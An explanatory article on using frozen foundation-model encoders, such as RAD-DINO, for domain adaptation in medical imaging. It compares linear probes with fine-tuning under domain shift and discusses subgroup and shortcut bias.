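# Frozen foundation models as feature extractors for domain adaptation: benefits, limits and the risk of inherited bias

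## What are frozen foundation models and domain adaptation?

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and intended for reuse on many tasks. Chatbots are built on foundation models for text. Others work on images, and many of those output only a list of numbers that summarises the picture. A hospital that wants software to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays can download such a model, freeze it by leaving its weights (the millions of numbers set during training) unchanged, and train a small classifier on the summaries. Developers freeze models mainly to save labelled data and computing, and often do so in pathology, according to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies.

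The hospital trained its classifier on its own patients and scanners. At a second hospital, with older patients and another make of scanner, the same classifier may do worse, sometimes much worse. Domain adaptation covers the methods for making it work at the second hospital, usually without asking radiologists there to label thousands of images. Freezing complicates this because the foundation model, by far the largest part of the classifier, can't be changed.

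### From an X-ray to a diagnosis

*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes RAD-DINO, a Microsoft Research foundation model for chest X-rays with 87 million weights. Its developers continued training DINOv2, a general image model, on 838,000 chest X-rays with no diagnoses attached. The training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student receives an image with patches blanked out, or a small crop of it, and training adjusts the student's weights to make its output match the teacher's output for the fuller view.

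RAD-DINO is an encoder, the part of a pretrained model that turns an input into features. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses it frozen to compute an embedding of each X-ray. Software first enlarges the X-ray to 518 × 518 pixels, and the encoder divides it into a grid of 37 × 37 patches. The encoder's layers then pass information between the patches and into one extra element, the class token, which represents the whole image. The class token's final value, a list of 768 numbers, is the embedding.

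The head, a small classifier trained on top of the embedding, does the rest. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole classifier in a form that simplifies to

f(x) = v·g(x)

where x is the image, g the encoder, g(x) the embedding and v the head's list of weights. The dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the products. With an embedding of only three numbers, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and a head of (0.4, 0.2, 0.6), the score is 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.2. Real heads also add a constant, so a linear head on RAD-DINO has 769 trainable numbers against the encoder's 87 million.

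To turn a score of 1.2 into a diagnosis, the logistic function first converts it to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone then chooses a cut-off. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, set theirs so that the classifier caught 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. Detecting a second finding, such as an enlarged heart, requires training a second head on the same 768 numbers. No head can recover information that the encoder left out of those numbers. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, found that this matters for small lesions.

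### AUROC and macro-F1

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly picked image without it. Suppose two pneumonia patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six sick–healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A linear head on frozen RAD-DINO reached 0.884 for pneumonia on a public test set of 5,337 X-rays. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can have a good AUROC and still raise far too many false alarms if the cut-off is badly chosen.

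Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of images belonging to the class that were assigned to it). If ten of 100 X-rays show pneumonia and a classifier marks all 100 healthy, its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for "healthy" and 0 for "pneumonia", so its macro-F1 is 0.47. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026), a benchmark of encoders for pathology, reports a worse case with seven classes of breast tissue and 33 labelled training images. A linear head on CLIP, a general image-and-text model, put 92% of the test images in a single class and had a macro-F1 of 0.08.

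### Which weights training changes

A linear probe is a linear head trained on frozen embeddings. In the notation above, training updates only v, and g keeps its pretrained weights. Full fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained g but updates v and g together on the new task.

The head can also be nonlinear. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) puts a two-layer head with about 2.1 million trainable weights on a frozen encoder, DINOv3-7B, whose embeddings are 4,096 numbers long. Unlike a linear probe, this head can draw curved boundaries between classes, so results from the two are not interchangeable.

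An adapter is a small trainable module added to a frozen encoder. It can sit on the encoder's output, which makes the classifier f(x) = v·a(g(x)), where the adapter a and the head weights v are trained and the encoder g is fixed. The first layer of a two-layer head does much the same job, so the distinction between a large head and an output adapter is partly a matter of naming. Other adapters sit inside the encoder. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), one of the most popular, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. A 768 × 768 weight matrix has about 590,000 weights, while a rank-8 LoRA module for it has 12,288.

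The position of an adapter matters more than its size. An adapter on the encoder's output does not change the embedding g(x), so a hospital can compute its embeddings once and store them. An adapter inside the encoder changes the embedding, even though the original weights stay fixed. Papers call the encoder "frozen" in both cases.

### Source domain, target domain and the shift between them

The source domain is the setting the labelled training data come from, and the target domain is the setting where the classifier will be used. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) formally defines a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs and labels. A domain shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) classifies domain shifts by which part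 of p(x, y) changes.

In a label shift, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change, but the images within each class look as they did before. In the data Zech and colleagues used, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If the two sets of X-rays had differed only in this proportion, a classifier moved from Mount Sinai to the NIH would still rank patients equally well, so its AUROC would stay the same, but its predicted probabilities of pneumonia would be far too high.

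In a covariate shift, the images change because of a new scanner or a different tissue stain, but a given image would still get the same label. In what Xiao and Snoek call a concept shift, the labelling rule changes. Koyun's benchmark shows how much the kind of shift can matter. When linear probes for lymph-node tumours were transferred between five hospitals that shared one definition of "tumour", their average AUROC was 0.885 to 0.996, depending on the encoder. In a second set of transfers, the tissue, the site and the meaning of the positive class all changed at once (for instance, from lymph-node tumours to types of colon polyp), and the average fell to roughly 0.50, which is chance level. The second result should not be counted against any adaptation method, because the probes had learned a different task.

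Real domain shifts combine several kinds of change. For example, Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's, and different text-analysis programs extracted the two sets of labels from the radiologists' reports.

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the source domain, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different distribution, here the target domain. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten real-world shifts, trained all the weights of its networks, with no frozen encoder, to detect tumour tissue. Accuracy was 93.2% at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% at a new one. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) did the same task with a network trained from scratch and reported in-distribution accuracy of 96.6%, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two new hospitals. A classifier's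 out-of-distribution accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the target domain.

The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Koh and colleagues point out that the target images may simply be harder, in which case some of the drop would remain even for a classifier trained on the target itself. The pneumonia study shows the problem. A network trained at Mount Sinai scored an AUROC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, a fall of 0.085. But a network trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 on NIH images. Measured against that, the cost of coming from elsewhere is 0.033. (The NIH network had less than a tenth as many pneumonia cases to train on, so 0.033 is probably too low.)

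Foundation models add a third body of data, the pretraining set, which can overlap with the target data. RAD-DINO's pretraining set included 368,960 images from MIMIC-CXR and 223,648 from CheXpert, two large public X-ray collections. Someone who trains a head on MIMIC-CXR and tests it on CheXpert will report an out-of-distribution result, which is correct by the usual definition, even though the encoder was pretrained on unlabelled CheXpert images. Kumar and colleagues assume in their theory that the pretraining data include inputs from both the source and the target. Images from a hospital that is not in any pretraining set are a harder test.

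### What data the adaptation can use

If the second hospital has labels for some of its own images, it can train a new head on them. "Domain adaptation" usually refers to the case where it has no labels, and researchers divide that case by which data are available and when.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | When the classifier changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adaptation | labelled images | unlabelled images | during training |
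| Source-free adaptation | gone; only the trained classifier remains | the whole unlabelled set | after training, before the first prediction |
| Test-time adaptation | gone; only the trained classifier remains | unlabelled images as they arrive | during use |
| Domain generalisation | labelled images, often from several domains | none | never; the training has to suffice |

When the source data is unavailable, the reason is usually privacy. The first hospital may be allowed to send a colleague 769 numbers and a link to a public encoder, but not its patients' X-rays.

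The names for adaptation settings overlap. Xiao and Snoek distinguish source-free adaptation from test-time adaptation because the latter happens along with prediction and needs no separate round of training, but Liang and colleagues count source-free adaptation as one kind of test-time adaptation. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) adds a setting close to that of a frozen foundation model, in which pretraining uses unlabelled data from outside the source domain and the source images pass through the network without changing any weights. The columns of the table are therefore a safer guide to what a method needs than the name its paper uses.

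Domain generalisation has changed most with the arrival of foundation models. Older methods tried to learn features that would work in any domain, using only the source images. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, describes a shift towards preserving what the pretrained model already contains and using the source labels mainly to fit it to the task. A linear probe applied unchanged at a new hospital is about the simplest example of this approach.

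### Two senses of bias

Researchers use "bias" for two faults that call for different tests.

One kind of bias is worse results for a group of people. It is measured by the subgroup gap, the difference in performance or error rate between groups. An average can hide a large gap. On a WILDS dataset of online comments, grouped by demographic identity, a classifier of toxic language was 92.2% accurate overall but only 56.0% accurate on the worst group. Every group was present in the training data, some in small numbers, so this example involves no new domain.

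The other sense is reliance on a signal of where the data came from. Such a signal is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Zech and colleagues pooled the Mount Sinai and NIH images and tested a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, regardless of how the lungs looked. Its AUROC was 0.861, because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. A network could easily detect the shortcut, identifying the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either place. A pneumonia network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on pooled test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone and 0.815 at a third hospital system in Indiana. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the first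 two hospitals. Training with a tenfold difference in prevalence gave a higher pooled score than training on a balanced set, but did not improve the score in Indiana.

Either fault can occur without the other. A classifier may rely on the hospital's signature and perform equally badly for all patients at the next hospital, or it may serve one group badly only because it had few examples of that group. Both faults can also occur together when one group of patients mostly attends one hospital.

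An embedding encodes an attribute if the attribute can be predicted from it. Encoding is not a bias in either sense. Pérez-García and colleagues predicted patients' sex from frozen RAD-DINO embeddings with 99.6% accuracy, and they consider this a strength of the encoder because doctors also take age and sex into account. A pneumonia head trained on the same 768 numbers may give that information a lot of weight or almost none.

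## Why do adaptation methods freeze the pretrained model?

Adaptation methods freeze the pretrained model mostly for practical reasons. A developer can run a frozen encoder once per image, save the embeddings and train heads on them. Freezing also lets developers use encoders whose weights are secret, and it leaves fewer parameters to train when labels are scarce. Researchers disagree more about whether freezing makes a classifier more accurate in a new domain.

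### Computing embeddings once

*Learning from Offline Foundation Features with Tensor Augmentations* (Konuk, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much computing a frozen encoder saves. Its method, LOFF-TA, runs each training image through the frozen encoder once and stores the features of every patch and the class token. It then trains the head, a small vision transformer, on the stored features. The paper compared LOFF-TA with full fine-tuning for two sizes of DINOv2, ViT-B (about as large as RAD-DINO) and ViT-G (1.1 billion weights).

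| Training set-up | ViT-B: images per second | ViT-B: GPU memory | ViT-G: images per second | ViT-G: GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77 | 28.2 GB | 6 | 345.2 GB |
| Frozen encoder, linear head, nothing stored | 153 | 1.8 GB | 14 | 7.2 GB |
| LOFF-TA | 227 | 13.2 GB | 218 | 13.2 GB |

Konuk and colleagues report that freezing the model makes training up to 37 times faster than full fine-tuning, with up to 26 times less GPU memory. Both figures come from ViT-G, which needed eight GPUs for full fine-tuning. With ViT-B, the architecture RAD-DINO uses, training was about three times faster and used half the memory, so a hospital adapting RAD-DINO would gain much less. Most of the speedup comes from storing the features. A frozen ViT-G that reprocesses every image on each pass processes only 14 images per second.

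The 37-fold figure also excludes the first run through the encoder. At the measured speeds, full fine-tuning of ViT-G would take nearly 12 hours for ten passes over one of the datasets, which has 25,333 images of skin lesions. LOFF-TA would need 15 minutes to compute the features and 19 minutes to train on them, making it about 20 times faster. The advantage grows with the number of passes and the number of heads a developer tries.

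In exchange, LOFF-TA gives up ordinary image augmentation. Developers usually flip, crop or rotate each training image at random each time it is used, so that the classifier doesn't learn accidental details. Every altered copy has its own features, which would need another run of the encoder and more disk space. For RAD-DINO, the features of all 1,369 patches and the class token take up about 4.2 MB per X-ray (at four bytes a number), or 420 GB for 100,000 X-rays before any augmentation. The class token alone takes up 3 KB, so someone training a linear probe on it could store features for dozens of altered copies of each X-ray, but would still have to run the encoder on every copy.

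LOFF-TA instead flips, crops and rotates the grid of stored features and adds random noise to it. This only approximates image augmentation, because flipping an image's features does not produce the features of the flipped image. For comparison, Konuk and colleagues trained the same head on the same frozen encoder with ordinary image augmentation. With ViT-G, the two versions scored within half a percentage point of each other on all seven datasets. With a smaller encoder from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, augmenting the features scored 5.4 points lower than augmenting the images on dog breeds. Full fine-tuning usually scored slightly higher than LOFF-TA, and much higher on the skin lesions.

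Adapters inside the encoder save much less, because they change the features during training, so the features can't be computed once and stored. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts small trainable modules between the frozen layers of an encoder to label every pixel of street scenes. With DINOv2-Large, training took 9.3 hours and 9.9 GB of memory, compared with 11.2 hours and 14.7 GB for full fine-tuning. For the largest encoders, though, even this kind of freezing can make the difference between being able to train and not. Full fine-tuning of InternVL-C, which has six billion weights, required 96 GB even with one image at a time. This was more than Wei and colleagues could use, so they trained 24 million added weights instead.

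### One encoder, many heads

Each new X-ray still has to go through the encoder, so storing features doesn't speed up the finished classifier. Sharing the encoder between tasks does reduce computation. Google's *CXR Foundation Model*, the documentation for a chest X-ray encoder, recommends generating each X-ray's embedding once and using it to detect fractures, find misplaced tubes and check image quality. A hospital with twenty linear heads would run the encoder once per X-ray, instead of the twenty runs needed for twenty fully fine-tuned models.

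Sharing the encoder also saves storage. Full fine-tuning of DINOv2-Large produces a new 1.22 GB model for every task, while Wei and colleagues needed to store only 0.09 GB per task, nearly all of it for the head. But the tasks also share the encoder's faults. If the embedding leaves out small lesions, all twenty heads will perform poorly on them.

### Encoders behind an interface

Sometimes developers have to keep the model frozen because they can't access its weights. In July 2022, *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (Uddin and Sellergren, 2022) announced that Google would let outside developers compute embeddings with CXR Foundation, its chest X-ray encoder. Developers sent in X-rays and got embeddings back, but Google kept the weights private, so nobody outside the company could fine-tune the encoder. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation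 Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), an audit that found demographic bias in the model, pointed out this restriction.

Google has since dropped this restriction. Some users had X-rays that were not allowed to leave their institutions, and many asked for a version they could download. In November 2024, *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models* (Thelin and Kirmizibayrak, 2024) announced the release of CXR Foundation's weights. Developers may fine-tune them, so freezing the model is now a choice. Google now lists CXR Foundation as a legacy model with open weights and has closed all its research interfaces. Google has not released the weights of CT Foundation, a related model for CT scans.

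An interface also leaves the provider in control of the embedding. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *Advanced AI Expands Possibilities of Chest X-Ray Classification*, Sellergren put the size of the original embedding at a few thousand numbers. According to Google's *CXR Foundation* model card, the main embedding of the current version has 24,576 (32 × 768). A head built for one won't fit the other, so users have to retrain every head when the version changes.

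### Too few labels to train the encoder

A network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise a few hundred training images without learning anything that applies to new patients. A small head on a frozen encoder has fewer adjustable weights, so it is less able to memorise the images.

The best-known example is the study behind CXR Foundation, *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data*. Chen, Nabulsi and colleagues (2022) pretrained encoders on 821,544 chest X-rays from India and the United States, then compared linear heads, small nonlinear heads and full fine-tuning on ten tasks. With only 528 training X-rays, a nonlinear head on frozen embeddings predicted severe COVID-19 outcomes with an AUROC of 0.75, better than full fine-tuning. For tuberculosis, 45 X-rays were enough for an AUROC of 0.95 on data from elsewhere, which was no worse than radiologists.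 Uddin and Sellergren report that frozen embeddings beat full fine-tuning on this task too.

The COVID-19 result is good evidence that freezing can work better when labels are few, but an AUROC of 0.75 is modest. The same study is also known for reducing the number of labels needed by up to 688 times, but that reduction came from pretraining on chest X-rays rather than everyday photographs, so it is little evidence for or against freezing.

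These comparisons also depend on how well the researchers tune the larger model. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares several ways of adapting an encoder, including a frozen version with only 385 trainable weights. In an early run, full fine-tuning looked clearly worse. The researchers had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for the whole encoder and a fixed number of passes. They later concluded that this set-up had caused the poor result, and gave the early layers smaller steps than the later ones. A frozen encoder requires none of these decisions, which helps a small hospital team but also means that a careless comparison will tend to favour freezing.

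In pathology, labels are also scarce because each one, such as whether the patient survived, usually applies to a whole slide, which is so large that software cuts it into tiles. The encoder computes an embedding for each tile, and the head combines them. Freezing the encoder is meant to avoid overfitting these small labelled sets, according to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*.

In unsupervised adaptation there are no target labels, so developers can't check whether further training is helping. Many methods train on pseudo-labels, which are the classifier's guesses about the target images, and training on wrong guesses can reinforce them. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) therefore trains only a small part of the model: one reference embedding per class and the scale and shift parameters in the encoder's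 normalisation layers. The other encoder weights stay frozen.

### Telling the encoder's effect from the head's

Freezing also makes experiments easier to interpret. If two heads receive the same embeddings and one does better, the difference must come from the heads or their training. *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology* (2026) saved its embeddings to disk so that every head trained on identical inputs.

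Researchers can also keep the head the same and change the encoder. *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?* (2026) gave each encoder the same head design and training schedule, so that differences in the results would reflect the pretrained features. Other differences in the set-up can still affect the comparison. In the thyroid study, MedSigLIP received images of 448 × 448 pixels and the other encoders received 224 × 224, which may account for some of the difference in their results.

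A frozen test measures how usable an encoder's features are without further training, so the encoder that scores best is not always the best one to fine-tune. *Brain4FMs* (2026), a benchmark of models for electrical brain signals, found a rank correlation of 0.82 between frozen and fully fine-tuned results, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. But individual models can gain a great deal from fine-tuning. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (2026) tested RETFound, a foundation model for images of the retina, by training a head on one collection and testing it on another. The AUROC was 0.697, while earlier researchers who fine-tuned RETFound on the same two collections had reached 0.822.

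### How common freezing is

Papers often describe freezing as increasingly common, and in domain-generalised segmentation it is. Schwonberg and Gottschalk's survey covers more than 40 methods, and most of the older ones train the encoder. Of the seven newer methods it groups under efficient fine-tuning, four (Rein, FADA, SET and MFuser) freeze all the pretrained weights and train added modules. SoRA adjusts only minor components of the weights, FisherTune trains the weights most sensitive to a change of domain, and VLTSeg trains the entire model. Seven methods is a small sample, and "frozen" here mostly means frozen layers with adapters between them.

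Some recent work on domain adaptation also uses strict freezing, in which the encoder's output for a given input never changes. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) trains about 6.3 million weights on top of frozen text encoders to recognise sentiment in new domains. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a linear head on a frozen CLIP encoder. *From Adults to Children* (2026) tests freezing as one option for moving chest X-ray classifiers from adult to child patients, comparing a linear probe with training the last part of the encoder and with full fine-tuning.

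Many methods still train the encoder. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) compares several of them, including SHOT, which keeps the head fixed and retrains the encoder so that target images fit the old class boundaries. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* (2026), which fully fine-tuned 34 encoders, reports that full fine-tuning is still the most common way to evaluate new models in that field. None of these papers counts methods by year across fields, so there is little evidence of a general trend toward freezing.

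Whether a method freezes its encoder probably depends more on the encoder's size than on the year. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026) froze DINOv3-7B, which has seven billion weights, and fine-tuned much smaller encoders. The smaller encoders scored higher on all seven datasets.

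## When does a frozen encoder transfer better than a fine-tuned one?

A frozen encoder tends to transfer better than a fine-tuned one when its features already suit the task and the target images differ a lot from the source images. Full fine-tuning usually does better when the features are poor or the two domains are close. Kumar and colleagues described this pattern in 2022 and explained it with a theory of feature distortion. Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit the pattern, but many current encoders don't have good enough features for the task, and newer ways of fine-tuning do less damage than the standard method did in 2022.

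### How fine-tuning distorts features

The theory concerns a very simple network. Its encoder is a matrix B, so the embedding of an input x is Bx and the prediction is f(x) = v·Bx. Full fine-tuning adjusts B and v together to reduce the squared error on the source data. A small training step on an input x with label y changes the embedding of any other input u by an amount proportional to

(y − f(x)) × (x·u) × v

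The first factor is the error on the training input. The second, x·u, measures how much the two inputs have in common. If u is perpendicular to x, this factor is zero and the embedding of u stays exactly as it was. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only along directions present in the training data. (For the same reason, it can leave a pretrained bias in place if nothing in the training data bears on it.)

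The uneven change does harm because both domains share one head. During training, the head adjusts to the changed features of the source images, so its weights are wrong for the target images, whose features training did not change.

For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers and the correct output is their sum, so the true weights are w = (1, 1). The encoder produces one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by a single number v. The encoder's weights start at (0.707, 0.707), which differ from the true weights only in scale. In every training input, the second number is zero.

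A linear probe keeps the encoder frozen, so its weight v must satisfy v × 0.707 = 1, which gives v = 1.414. At (0, 1), a kind of input that never occurred in training, it correctly predicts 1.414 × 0.707 = 1.

Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and b₁ together, while b₂ stays fixed. Each update to v is proportional to b₁, and each update to b₁ is proportional to v, so with very small steps v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, and v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −0.5. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1, because the training error is then zero. These two conditions give b₁ ≈ 1.13 and v ≈ 0.88. The classifier now fits the training data, but at (0, 1) it predicts 0.88 × 0.707, or about 0.62.

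Stopping early would not help, because the prediction at (0, 1) only climbs from 0 to 0.62 as the head grows from 0 to 0.88 during training, and never gets near 1. Starting from the probed head does help. With v = 1.414 the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning leaves the features undistorted. LP-FT uses this idea by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

The probe predicts better in this example only because the encoder started in the right direction. If the encoder had started at (0.5, 0.866), giving too much weight to the second number, training the probe would give v = 2 and a prediction of 1.73 at (0, 1). Fine-tuning from v = 0 would predict 0.81, which is much closer to 1.

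Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks with many features. If the pretrained features are perfect, a linear probe has no out-of-distribution error, but fine-tuning from a random or zero head has some throughout training. Fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in the unseen directions, so the classifier can be right there only if the head comes close to the ideal one. But the encoder changes along with the head, so by the time the head has moved that far, the features of the source images have moved too, and the classifier gets those images wrong.

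The theory favours fine-tuning on in-distribution data. If the features are slightly wrong, no head can fit all the source data, but fine-tuning can correct the features. The proofs assume linear encoders, squared error and infinitely small training steps. Real image encoders meet none of these assumptions, so support for the theory comes largely from experiments.

### The ten-dataset experiment

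Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on six source datasets and tested them on ten target datasets. In one case, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder when the source was ImageNet and ResNet-50 encoders for the rest. They chose learning rates using only source images, as a developer without target labels would have to.

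| Training | Average accuracy in distribution | Average accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was more accurate than a linear probe on the frozen encoder in distribution (about 85% vs. 83%) but less accurate out of distribution (about 59% vs. 66%). LP-FT, which trains a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole model, scored about 1 point higher than full fine-tuning in distribution and about 10 points higher out of distribution.

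The seven-point gap between probing and fine-tuning is very uneven. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from three of the ten targets:

- DomainNet, with training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings (79.7% for the probe, 55.5% for fine-tuning)
- ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings (70.6% and 52.4%)
- ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong (45.7% and 27.8%)

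The probe's average lead across the other seven targets is only about one point. On DomainNet, fine-tuning also did worse in distribution, scoring 84.5% against the probe's 89.4%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images was too small, so ordinary overfitting may explain some of that gap.

The experiment also tested the mechanism. On Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The source embeddings moved farther, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. In the two-number example the target's features don't move at all, but real photographs from two domains evidently have a lot in common. LP-FT provides better evidence for the theory, because it moved the embeddings roughly a twentieth as far as fine-tuning did and had the highest average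 accuracy in both settings.

When Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using target labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have, fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe. Training for too long therefore doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning did worse.

The same paper reports two conditions under which fine-tuning beat the probe, and both follow from the theory. The first is weaker features. When MoCo-v1 replaced the later MoCo-v2 as the encoder, fine-tuning scored 71% on Living-17's target images and the probe scored 66%. The second is a small shift. On CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of the source dataset CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the probe scored 82.7%. Fine-tuning also won on ImageNetV2, a similar imitation of ImageNet.

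### Medical images

The medical evidence seems at first to support fine-tuning. Palés Huix, Ganeshan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?*, compared frozen and unfrozen versions of eight encoders, all pretrained on general images. The tasks involved retinal photographs, mammograms, skin lesions and chest X-rays. With a linear head, unfreezing the encoder improved all 32 results. For DINOv2, AUROC on chest X-rays rose from 0.722 to 0.812, and recall on skin lesions from 0.569 to 0.859.

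But these test images came from the same datasets as the training images. Without a domain shift, the distortion theory also predicts that fine-tuning will do better, especially when the features were learned from everyday photographs. The study is good evidence against freezing a general encoder for use at the hospital that supplied the training data, but it doesn't show which approach works better at a different hospital.

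Part of the loss came from the linear head. When Palés Huix and colleagues put a trainable transformer on top of the frozen DINOv2 instead, recall on skin lesions rose to 0.790 and the AUROC on chest X-rays to 0.798. They then froze the encoders one block at a time, starting from the input. Freezing the first eight blocks (of twelve in DINOv2's ViT-B) reduced performance only slightly, but freezing more caused a steep drop for almost every encoder. The later layers seem to be too specialised for the original training.

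*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) also found, using linear probes, that features from the middle of the encoder worked better than those from the end when the new images differed strongly from the pretraining images. A poor result from a probe on the final layer therefore doesn't prove that the encoder lacks useful features.

*From Adults to Children* adds a domain shift, from adult to child patients. It used no images of children for training or for choosing a model. The table shows AUROC averaged over five labels and orders the encoders by their probes' scores on adults. Partial fine-tuning trains the head and the last block or stage of the encoder.

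| Encoder | Adults: linear probe | Children: linear probe | Children: partial fine-tuning | Children: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| MedCLIP | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.743 | 0.718 |
| DINOv2 | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.734 | 0.711 |
| BioViL-T | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.583 | 0.682 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.631 | 0.664 |
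| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.744 | 0.468 | 0.504 | 0.508 |
| CLIP | 0.732 | 0.530 | 0.507 | 0.685 |

The mean score on children rose with more training, from 0.607 for probes to 0.658 for partial fine-tuning and 0.690 for full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning improved scores on children only for the five encoders with the lowest adult scores. The three with the highest adult scores did slightly worse on children after full fine-tuning, although their scores on adults rose by 0.004 to 0.009. This is the same trade-off as in 2022, but much smaller. For RAD-DINO, the drop on children was well within the variation between training runs.

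If the pattern holds elsewhere, developers could decide whether to freeze an encoder by training a probe on the source data, which requires no target labels. They would keep the encoder frozen if its probe did well compared with probes on other encoders. However, eight encoders and one shift are little evidence for a rule, and the children's dataset has few positive cases for some of the findings, which makes those scores noisy.

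The choice of encoder mattered more than whether it was frozen or fine-tuned. RAD-DINO is DINOv2 with further training on chest X-rays, and the two have the same architecture and size. On children, frozen RAD-DINO scored 0.792 and frozen DINOv2 scored 0.572. Full fine-tuning raised DINOv2's score to 0.711, still well below that of frozen RAD-DINO. Medical pretraining doesn't guarantee good transfer, though. BioViL-T was trained on medical images and text, but its probe did worse than random guessing on children.

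### Other recent comparisons

The clearest counterexample uses one of the datasets from 2022. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, trained classifiers on one DomainNet domain at a time and tested them on the others. Average out-of-distribution accuracy was lowest for linear probes (61%) and highest for full fine-tuning (73%). Five methods that train only a small number of weights, including LoRA, came close to full fine-tuning.

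One difference between the studies is that Li and colleagues reported the best target accuracy at any point in training, which favours methods whose accuracy later declines. That probably doesn't explain the 12-point gap, because choosing the stopping point and learning rate on target data raised fine-tuning's accuracy by only 2 points in the 2022 experiments. A more likely explanation is the encoder. Li and colleagues used one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images, and its features may not be good enough for sketches and clip art. This is a guess, because neither study varied the encoder alone on DomainNet.

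Freezing can also limit the benefit of better training data. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested whether classifiers recognise objects outside their usual surroundings. A standard linear probe on DINOv3 had a gap of 23.9 points between typical and atypical scenes. Adding training images with objects pasted into other scenes reduced the gap to 6.0 points at best. With full fine-tuning, the same images removed the gap. The paper suggests that the frozen features tie objects to what usually appears beside them, and that a linear head can't fully separate the two.

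Other results favour freezing most of the encoder. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained models to find manipulated regions in photographs and tested them on other datasets. LoRA modules inside an otherwise frozen DINOv3 reached an average F1 of 0.847, compared with 0.826 for full fine-tuning. With a much smaller training set, full fine-tuning collapsed. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that a new method using frozen features beat fine-tuning the same medical imaging model on every dataset. But that method does more than train a plain head, so the gain can't be attributed to freezing alone.

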